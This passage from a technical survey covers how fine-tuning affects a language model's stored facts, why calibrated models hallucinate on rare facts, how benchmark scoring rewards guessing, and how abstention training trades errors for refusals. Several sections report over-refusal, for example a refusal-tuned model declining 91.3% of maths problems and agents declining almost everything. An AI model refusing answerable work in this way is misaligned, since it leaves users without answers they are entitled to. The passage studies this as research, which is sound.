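To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names like "Bergadena", built from pieces of real place names, and others had random codes. Learning a million facts about the places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while learning a million about the places with codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the damage grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities.

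Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones, and that a general shortage of capacity is not the main cause of forgetting. But the experiment may not have used much of the model's capacity. Identifying one of about 200 countries takes under 8 bits, so a million such facts need about 8 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, 1.5 billion weights could hold about 3 billion bits.

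In their mathematical account, a model is more likely to lose a fact when it resembles the new facts and when the correct answer has only a small lead over its nearest rival. Rare facts probably have smaller leads, so one would expect the model to lose them first. The experiments don't show whether this happens, because they tracked only facts the model had always got right.

Kaplan and colleagues also found two ways to limit the damage. Updating only the attention layers kept accuracy on old facts at 93%, but almost completely prevented the model from learning new ones. Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while penalizing changes in its output probabilities relative to an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2.

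They then fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a real collection of instructions and answers. Its accuracy on held-out facts fell to 79.5%, 7.4 points below the best level in any run. It finished at 86.0% with attention-only training and 85.2% with self-distillation, both higher than before fine-tuning. So instruction training can improve access to facts when it doesn't also disturb the stored facts.

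The choice of training examples also affects how well a model recalls facts it has already learned. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on the birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities of invented people. When every example of one type was new to the model, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on real facts from Wikidata. Keeping some familiar examples of the same type considerably reduced these losses, even with the same proportion of new facts. The models' attention to the person's name had weakened, and a small amount of familiar material late in training largely restored it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites related work by Ghosal and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on widely known facts were more accurate than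 models fine-tuned on obscure ones. A developer who adds a large batch of obscure birthdays during alignment could therefore make the model less accurate on birthdays it had already learned.

### Answers in the wrong form

Some apparent forgetting is only a change in how the model words its answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions with explanations. The model's score on TriviaQA, graded by exact match to the expected wording, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on broad multiple-choice exams barely changed.

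Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model had got right before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of these cases, the answer was too wordy or in the wrong format. A prompt with four worked examples recovered 90.0% of the 300, so the model still had most of these facts and could retrieve them. The score on PopQA, which has more questions about obscure subjects, also fell, from 19.3% to 11.6%. They didn't analyze those failures in the same way, so fine-tuning may have damaged the model's knowledge of some rare facts.

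### Forgetting that reverses

Researchers use the term spurious forgetting for cases in which a model stops giving an answer that its weights still hold. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen. New facts of the same kind share features such as the form of the question, so learning them pushes the model's internal state for all similar questions in one direction, towards the new answers. The model then favours the new answers over the old ones, even though the information that distinguishes one old fact from another is mostly intact.

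The researchers first saw this in a small transformer trained on invented biographies. During fine-tuning on new people, the model's recall of one group of old facts fell to 12%. But for 86% of those facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in that group. As the model learned each new fact individually, this partly undid the shift shared by the old facts, and some recall returned without further training on them. Recall then fell more slowly as separate changes to each old fact built up.

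Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people or about real products whose makers it didn't know. They tracked 422 old facts, which the model recalled with 87% accuracy before fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, they took the change since the start of fine-tuning and subtracted its top singular component, the strongest pattern in that change. That component accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

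| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled after fine-tuning | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The subtraction adds no information about the old answers beyond what was already in the weights, so the recovered facts must have survived fine-tuning. In the last row, the subtraction reversed three-quarters of the loss. It also lowered recall of the new products from 100% to 66%, because the shared direction included part of what the model had just learned.

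The experiment used a single pretrained model and new facts whose answers didn't overlap with the old ones. The team didn't divide the old facts by frequency. A weakly stored fact that appeared only once in training might be more prone to the slower loss, which the subtraction can't reverse.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one at a time. When they trained on repeated copies of a single statement of each fact, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly. Nearly all of this difference came from how they trained the later facts, since an early fact survived about equally well whether they had taught it with repetition or variety.

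In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about a fact, but the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact added later, which suggests that newer facts were blocking older ones. The retained log-probability is weaker evidence of storage than Palit's recovered answers, because it is measured over the whole sentence. A model might remember that a sentence about Holdner mentions a birthday but lose the date. O'Neill and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't show that the lost facts were recoverable.

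### Telling erasure from lost access

When recall falls after alignment training, the easiest check is to accept correct answers in any format and try a prompt with worked examples. Changing the wording of the question can also help, but a model that fails every paraphrase may still store the fact. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026) found that phrasing could change a model's reliance on its memory by up to 80 percentage points when the prompt contradicted a stored fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models appear to store the same fact separately for different task formats. If so, fine-tuning could erase the copy a model uses for open questions and leave the one it uses for multiple choice.

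Letting the model think before it answers is a more informative test, provided that the developer also asks about facts the model never knew. If thinking helps the model give many of the lost birthdays but almost none of the ones it never learned, the lost dates were probably still in the weights. If thinking helps with neither, the result is unclear, because the training or edit may have damaged the model's ability to reason its way to a fact.

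Relearning can give firmer evidence that lost facts are still stored. A developer could compare how quickly the model relearns lost birthdays with how quickly it learns new ones, though faster relearning might reflect only partial storage. The developer could get stronger evidence by retraining the model on half of the lost birthdays and testing it on the other half. The model can't infer one stranger's birthday from another's, so any dates that return in the second half must have been in the weights. Palit and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which brief training on a few old examples reversed forgetting.

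This test can miss facts too. In Palit's simplest model, practising 16 of 128 old facts during fine-tuning raised the lowest accuracy on the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. Practice on other facts counteracts a shift that the facts share but does little to repair damage specific to one fact.

Methods that suppress memorization need the same tests. If private training stopped a model from learning a date, no prompt can recover it. The effect of the curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues is harder to judge. The edit deletes parts of the weights, so some facts may be gone, but changing the positions of the prompts brought back some of the recitation. WikiProfile's encoding test could be misleading here because it has a model continue a passage from its training text, and the edit suppresses a similar ability. A model could fail that test for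 a date and still produce the date after the developer retrains it on other people's birthdays. Anyone who had used the edit to remove private data would need to know that the data could come back this way.

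## Calibration on facts seen once

Retraining on other people's birthdays can bring back only dates that a model has stored, not birthdays that never appeared in the training text. Nobody can list these missing facts, but the share of singletons roughly estimates how often a model will encounter them. It also sets a lower limit on how often a model that predicts text well will write falsehoods, unless further training prevents them.

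### Estimating the missing facts

Suppose someone shuffles 1,001 pages that each give one person's birthday, then sets the last page aside. That person's birthday is missing from the other 1,000 pages only if it appears on exactly one of the 1,001. Every page is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the birthday is missing equals the expected share of singletons (pages whose fact appears on no other page) among the 1,001. A developer who has only the first 1,000 pages can use the share of singletons among those instead. By a limit proved in *Answer or Abstain* (2026), this changes the expected result by less than 0.04 percentage points.

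This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the missing mass, the chance that the next fact is missing from the training text. In the earlier example with 500 minor figures and 500,000 strangers, about 684 of the 1,000 pages gave singletons, and the missing mass was 68.3%, so a model that retained every date could answer only about 32% of the questions.

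### Why calibrated models write falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a limit on hallucination. In their simplified setting, each training document states at most one fact, and every stated fact is true. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate what for lunch, where and on which day. False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and nothing in the training text helps a model tell which unseen statements are true. The model writes statements without a prompt.

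Kalai and Vempala define calibration by comparing how often a model writes statements with how often real text contains them, whereas the usual definition compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. Suppose a model writes each of three statements once in 10,000 documents. Real text contains the first twice in 10,000 documents, the second once, and the third never, because it is false. The average is one per 10,000 documents for both the model and the text, so the model is calibrated on this group even though it sometimes writes the false statement.

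The definition counts different wordings of a fact as the same statement. Calibration on single tokens would mean little here, since old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated in that sense but mostly wrote gibberish.

The proof runs roughly as follows, for a missing mass of 20%:

1. A fifth of the facts in new text would be ones that the model has never seen.
2. A calibrated model must therefore give about a fifth of its probability to unseen statements. Averaging within groups can shift some of this to facts it has seen, but unseen statements are so numerous that the shift is tiny.
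3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true. Since nearly all of them are false, nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods.

Replacing the missing mass with the share of singletons gives a limit that holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to make it calibrated. With a million documents, 20% singletons, 5% miscalibration and a million falsehoods for every fact, at least 20% − 5% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 14.3%, of the model's statements are false.

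The limit is useless for birthdays, because each has only 364 false alternatives and the third term comes to 82 percentage points. *Innovation* (2026) also points out that the third term stays small only if unseen facts are about equally likely to turn up in text. Without that assumption, the term grows with the amount of training text until the limit no longer rules anything out.

The limit also doesn't explain invented scholarly references. Authors, journals and indexes all publicize papers, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of these errors, which would fit the storage bounds on false positives.

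### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that answer prompts and can decline. They start from an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Half of the test answers come from the training distribution and are valid, and the other half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can do this task by accepting an answer when its probability exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that

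rate of false answers ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged answers − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's answers pass the threshold and how often answers from the training distribution do.

If we ignore for now the option of declining to answer, a model that has never seen a particular birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It correctly rejects the false dates but also rejects the true one, which makes up half of the test. The rate of misjudged answers is therefore 50%, and δ is zero, so the formula gives a false-answer rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

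The factor of two comes from the two kinds of misjudgement. Each falsehood above the threshold has at least twice as much weight among the model's answers as in the test, where errors share only half of the weight. When a valid answer falls below the threshold, the model has given it too little probability. If δ is small, the model must still put about the right total probability below the threshold, and nearly all of that goes to errors.

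Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the total probability of answers above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling them all down or up would reduce the training loss. Training should make that correction if the model is flexible enough.

For arbitrary facts, the result again depends on singletons, but the correction for the number of alternatives is much smaller. With 100 million training examples, 20% singletons and δ = 0, at least about 18% of a model's answers about birthdays are false. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner with an error rate of at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound can't be much higher.

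### Escaping the limit by declining

A model that gives only birthdays it has seen, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never writes a false birthday in this setting. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is miscalibrated. If the missing mass is 20%, real text gives unseen birthdays 20% of the time and the model never does, so its miscalibration is 20%. Subtracting that from a singleton share of 20% gives a minimum rate of false birthdays of zero.

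Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem concerns models that imitate the frequencies of text, which an assistant doesn't need to do. But adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text isn't enough to prevent hallucination, because a calibrated model would copy how often people decline to answer in that text and still invent dates when imitating people who do answer.

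The model that declines is miscalibrated in the sense that it predicts the text of obituaries poorly, but when asked, it can still say accurately how sure it is of a birthday. An assistant should give up calibration in predicting text and keep calibration in reporting its confidence.

### Repeating examples to reduce hallucination

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on trained models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, where they call singletons "monofacts". They began with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. The models trained on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 new ones. They varied how often the training records repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration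 also rose, which may explain why hallucination grew only half as fast as the share of singletons.

They then deliberately increased miscalibration by giving extra weight to 312 records in training sets of 5,000, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Giving extra weight to every record had no effect because it left the proportions unchanged.

A similar experiment used 10,000 invented biographies and existing language models. The largest highlighted effect was in T5-Small with 27.65% singletons, where repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions, such as someone's birthday, stayed about the same as before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slightly, but hallucination stayed higher.

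The best timing for repetition depended on the model's design. Late repetition helped both T5 models but increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Early repetition reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8 to 10%. Combining early and late repetition did not help either design.

Miao and Kearns conclude that developers should reconsider removing duplicates everywhere, but their results support a narrower change. Repetition doesn't teach a model birthdays it never saw. Copying every page once would eliminate singletons without changing the missing mass, so the Good–Turing estimate would fail, because it works only for independent pages. Miao and Kearns attribute the benefit of repetition to a shift of probability towards repeated facts, which makes the model less likely to generate uncertain ones.

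Repeating some examples helps when a model chooses what to write about, as it did in Miao and Kearns's hallucination test. It helps less when a user asks about Mia Holdner and her obituary isn't among the repeated examples. Miao and Kearns chose the examples at random and suspect that repeating those seen only once would work better. They also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often. They didn't measure recitation, which deduplication is meant to prevent. A developer could still remove duplicates before repeating selected facts in varied wording.

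### Why tests reward guessing

Alignment training could teach a model to decline instead, but developers choose between models partly by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at Holdner's birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than declining. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and the credit was minimal.

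They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows below apply penalties to the same answers:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions if errors cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points if each error costs 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
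| Points if each error costs 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many false answers. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so much of o4-mini's apparent lead in knowledge came from guessing more often.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and charging t/(1 − t) points for an error. A right answer still earns one point and declining earns zero. For an answer with probability p of being right,

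expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80%, it is 0.2, so the model should answer. Giving t points for declining and none for an error creates the same incentive.

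In *Answer or Abstain*, this kind of scoring changes which learner does best in the worst case. When t is at least 0.5, the best learner never gives a wrong answer, and its expected loss equals the missing mass. At t = 0.75, a learner that always answers has twice that expected loss.

No single threshold suits every question, because a wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore want test prompts to include the penalty for a wrong answer, which they call an open rubric. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, and a simple safeguard replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed.

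Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's right answers fell from about 49 to 42 per 100 questions, and its wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the prompts stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of declining.

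The seven right answers that GPT-5 lost are over-refusals, and losing them is worthwhile if the threshold is high enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, even though the prompts stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Users also rarely state a threshold, so a model that handles open rubrics well would still have to infer the stakes of an ordinary question.

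### When average calibration hides rare facts

The scoring rule only works if a model's confidence is accurate for the question at hand, and a model can be calibrated on average without meeting that condition. Suppose it states 80% confidence in every answer to 1,000 questions, and errors cost 3 points:

| | Common facts | Rare facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
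| Right | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| Total score | 360 | −160 | 200 |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall. Its 80% confidence is above the 75% threshold, so it answers every question and loses a net 160 points on the rare facts.

Lowering the model's confidence to 35% on rare facts and raising it to 85% on common ones would make it calibrated in both groups. It would then decline all 100 rare questions and score 360, but users would lose 35 correct answers. To keep those answers and still decline the wrong ones, the model has to be more confident on rare facts when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers call this discrimination, and calibration doesn't guarantee it. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found that discrimination was weak for every method they tested in languages with little training text. They argue that this makes good calibration less useful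 in those languages.

Kalai and colleagues add that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, has no calibration error.

### Measurements by frequency

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured calibration separately for common and rare facts. They sorted the 14,267 questions in PopQA by how many people view the answer's Wikipedia page, then compared the top and bottom thirds. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Models that first declined then had to give a best guess, so these figures cover every question:

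| Model | Facts | Wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Common | 40.3% | 0.073 |
| GPT-5 mini | Rare | 69.9% | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | Common | 46.0% | 0.264 |
| GPT-4o mini | Rare | 78.7% | 0.479 |

Calibration error was nearly three times as high on rare facts as on common ones for GPT-5 mini, and almost twice as high for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini was better at choosing which answers to withhold when the facts were rare. Zong and colleagues gave it a short list of principles about honesty and evidence, and told it that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and declining earned 0.4, which makes answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence. It then withheld 71.5% of its wrong answers about rare facts and kept 85.3% of its right ones, compared with 58.2% and 80.6% for common facts.

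GPT-5 mini became more cautious, but less selectively. Compared with a prompt that offered no points for declining, the share of wrong answers about rare facts that it withheld rose by 42 percentage points, but the share of right ones that it gave fell by 18 points. The same instructions can therefore make one model withhold more true rare facts than another.

Calibration can get worse even where a model's stated confidence still ranks its answers well. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.42 on less rare diseases and 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. On the ultra-rare diseases, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time, but higher token probability only 36% of the time. A developer who used token probability to decide which answers to decline would tend to keep wrong answers over right ones. Very few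 answers were right, so even with a good ranking, few would be safe to give.

Models that recommend products also fail to lower their confidence when the products are less familiar. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), 52.1% of Mistral's Amazon recommendations existed in the catalogue when users' target products were popular, compared with 28.2% when the targets were obscure. For Claude, the share fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Average confidence barely changed for either model.

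*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) seems to show the opposite. On its multiple-choice questions, models were right 45% of the time when they chose an obscure option and 3% when they chose a popular one, with similar confidence. But the paper groups answers by the popularity of the option the model chose, not of the correct option. A model asked about an obscure person may confidently name a famous one. This paper would count that error as overconfidence about a popular option, while a study that groups answers by the rarity of the fact would count it as overconfidence about a rare fact.

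None of these measurements includes how often a fact appears in the training text. They show that calibration tends to worsen as subjects become less familiar, but not how bad it is for facts seen only once.

### Calibration after alignment training

Pretrained models start out fairly well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions, counting answers with the same meaning as the same answer. Nearly all the pretrained models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Alignment training could disrupt this calibration, and so could letting a model reason before it answered mathematics questions. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, also show calibration getting worse after reinforcement learning.

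Some of the damage to calibration may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers tested aligned models only in that format, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of alignment training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that aligned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. A developer might therefore get a more accurate confidence estimate by presenting the model's answer to it as someone else's.

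That may not help with the most confident errors about rare facts. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined false answers that models gave a probability of at least 95%. On PopQA, the first token of the true answer had a median rank of 42 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 16 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In about 35% of Mistral's errors, that token wasn't in the top 100. For common facts, the true answer usually ranked much higher. A threshold of 75% would accept all these false answers, and the next few candidates would seldom include the true answer.

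Further training can improve average calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence in a Qwen3-4B model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. For factual questions, the training examples came from the model's own correct answers. But a model gives few correct answers about rare facts to train on, and the paper reports results for whole benchmarks, including TriviaQA, without separating facts by frequency. After this training, a model could still be as overconfident about rare facts as the one in the two-group example.

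## Training a model to decline without losing rare facts

A model that is overconfident about rare facts can still avoid most false answers if it declines to answer often enough. Developers can train it to say "I don't know", or train it to report its confidence and use a separate rule to choose which answers to show. Either approach also withholds some true answers, and a disproportionate share of those are likely to be rare facts.

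### Refusal tuning

The simplest method is to show the model examples of declining. R-Tuning, an influential version from 2024, finds training questions that the model can't answer, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a variant that asks each question 256 times. The training loss is the usual one:

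loss = −ln P(target | question)

The target is the correct answer if at least one of the 256 attempts was right, and "I don't know" otherwise.

This rule can train a model to state rare facts it doesn't know. A model that guessed Mia Holdner's birthday at random would hit the right date at least once in 256 attempts about half the time. Training would then push it to state that date, and Kaplan and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning encourages hallucination. A rule based on a single attempt has the opposite problem. If the model gives the right date 40% of the time, that rule has a 60% chance of labelling the question "I don't know" and training the model to suppress the date.

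The model may also learn to decline far too many questions. Wei and colleagues refusal-tuned a model on factual questions and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model had solved 83.0% of the problems before the tuning, but afterwards it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that refusal tuning can also leave models too willing to answer, and tries to avoid both errors by basing the labels on the model's internal beliefs.

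### Rewarding right, wrong and declined answers differently

Reinforcement learning doesn't need fixed labels, because it scores whatever the model currently says. The usual reward treats declining as a wrong answer, so guessing always pays. TruthRL separates the two:

reward = +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining, −1 for a wrong answer

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer when p is above 50%. If declining earns d instead, the threshold becomes (1 + d)/2. A reward of 0.5 for declining should make the model answer only when p is above 75%, and a reward of −0.5 should make it answer when p is above 25%.

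TruthRL uses GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the usual reward gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. TruthRL's reward gives "I don't know" a positive advantage.

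Wei and colleagues trained two models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. These are average closed-book results, as percentages of all questions:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Refusal tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
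| Usual reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

TruthRL removed most of the false answers and kept far more right ones than refusal tuning did, but the share of right answers lost varied by benchmark. On HotpotQA, Qwen's right answers fell by 9%, from 24.6 to 22.5 per 100 questions. On MuSiQue, they fell by more than half, from 7.9 to 3.6 per 100. MuSiQue's questions are hard because they take several steps, not because the facts are rare, but we would expect the same pattern if training removes uncertain right answers first.

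The advantage formula suggests how this happens. Suppose a model gives Holdner's true birthday in 5% of its attempts. In a group of eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that none is right, and then training can reinforce only declining. Even a group with two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know" has an average reward of −0.375, so training reinforces declining along with the right date. It reinforces the right date more strongly, which could help the model recall it, but only in groups where that date appears. For a common fact that the model usually gets right, the average is positive and training discourages declining.

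*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes how models that answer from supplied evidence become too cautious when training contains few questions that are hard but answerable. Declining is an easy way to earn a reward, while answering earns one only if the model accepts the evidence and then gets the answer right. To counter this, the paper adds more hard but answerable questions by mixing irrelevant text into evidence that still contains the answer. For a model that answers from memory, the equivalent would be to include many questions about rare facts that it can recall with some difficulty.

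In an extreme case, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a reward of just 0.05 for declining made search agents that were trained from scratch decline 99.9% of the time. An agent that rarely succeeds early in training can earn more by taking a small, certain reward than by trying to answer.

### What abstention training does on harder questions

Comparing these methods is difficult because a model can reduce its errors just by answering less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained three models with each of three methods and recorded both the share of questions answered and the share of those answers that were wrong. Besides R-Tuning and TruthRL, they tested UCPO, a 2026 successor to TruthRL that adjusts the rewards during training. Averaging their results over the three models gives:

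| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Answers that were wrong | PopQA: answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 60.9% | 14.5% | 21.7% | 29.0% |
| TruthRL | 80.3% | 14.2% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| UCPO | 58.7% | 10.8% | 34.6% | 53.6% |

On PopQA, whose subjects are more obscure, the models declined far more questions, and the answers they did give were wrong at least twice as often. Some of the extra refusals were justified, since models can correctly answer fewer of these questions. But the higher error rate shows that the models were also worse at selecting which questions to answer. The two sets differ in more than popularity, and Zhang and colleagues don't divide PopQA's questions by how obscure they are.

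They also separate answering better from declining better. If c is the share of questions answered and r₀ is the error rate before any training or declining, then

error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans is the number of wrong answers training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 40 and declines 60, of which 50 would have been wrong, and it has corrected a net four answers. Dividing each count by the 40 questions answered gives an error rate of 1.5 − 0.1 − 1.25 = 0.15, or six wrong answers out of 40.

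Averaged over nine combinations of model and question set, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had not answered correctly, a measure called G_dis. The original model had answered the other 16% or so correctly, so declining them was over-refusal if the trained model could still have answered them. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how widely their meanings vary, did equally well without abstention training, with a G_dis of 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

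Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and used an adjustable confidence threshold outside the model to decide when to decline. They estimated confidence with semantic entropy or with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the error rate with the probe was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. On PopQA, in the comparison with the standard version of TruthRL, the average error rate was 26.6% with semantic entropy, 28.2% with the probe and 29.5% with TruthRL.

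An external threshold improves accuracy only slightly, but it also keeps the model's answers about rare facts. A developer can lower the threshold for uses where errors do little harm, or show the answer with a warning. A model trained to decline produces no answer when it declines, and retraining it with a different reward may not help. When Zhang and colleagues raised TruthRL's reward for declining from −0.5 to 0.5, Llama 3.1 8B declined less often, answering 45.5% of PopQA's questions instead of 38.2%.

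In Wei and colleagues' own tests with retrieved documents, the same change did have the expected effect, raising the share declined from 15.4% to 33.7%. Adjusting the reward for declining evidently isn't a dependable way to control how often a model declines.

*TIAR* (2026), another successor that changes the reward during training, was designed for unanswerable questions. Across the versions it compares, models declined 96 to 100% of questions whose answers nobody knows but only 46 to 47% of questions with a false premise. Success on unanswerable questions is weak evidence of how a model will handle rare facts, because those questions have answers that the model may or may not have stored.

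### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of training a model to decline, developers can have it give an answer with a confidence q, and reward it for being right about both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting p as its confidence.

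Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA with some of the supporting paragraphs missing. Calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. On six other datasets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA, average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46. Because that average covers mathematics, common sense and trivia, it doesn't show how the model's confidence in its correct answers about rare facts changed.

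Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward as RLCR in a different way. They first stated a confidence threshold t in each prompt and subtracted t/(1 − t) points for an error. The threshold had little effect on the model, which declined too often even when errors carried no penalty. They then had the model state a confidence q instead. They calculated the reward it would earn at each possible threshold, on a scale from −1 to 1, and averaged over all of them. If every threshold is equally likely, the average is 2qy − q², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

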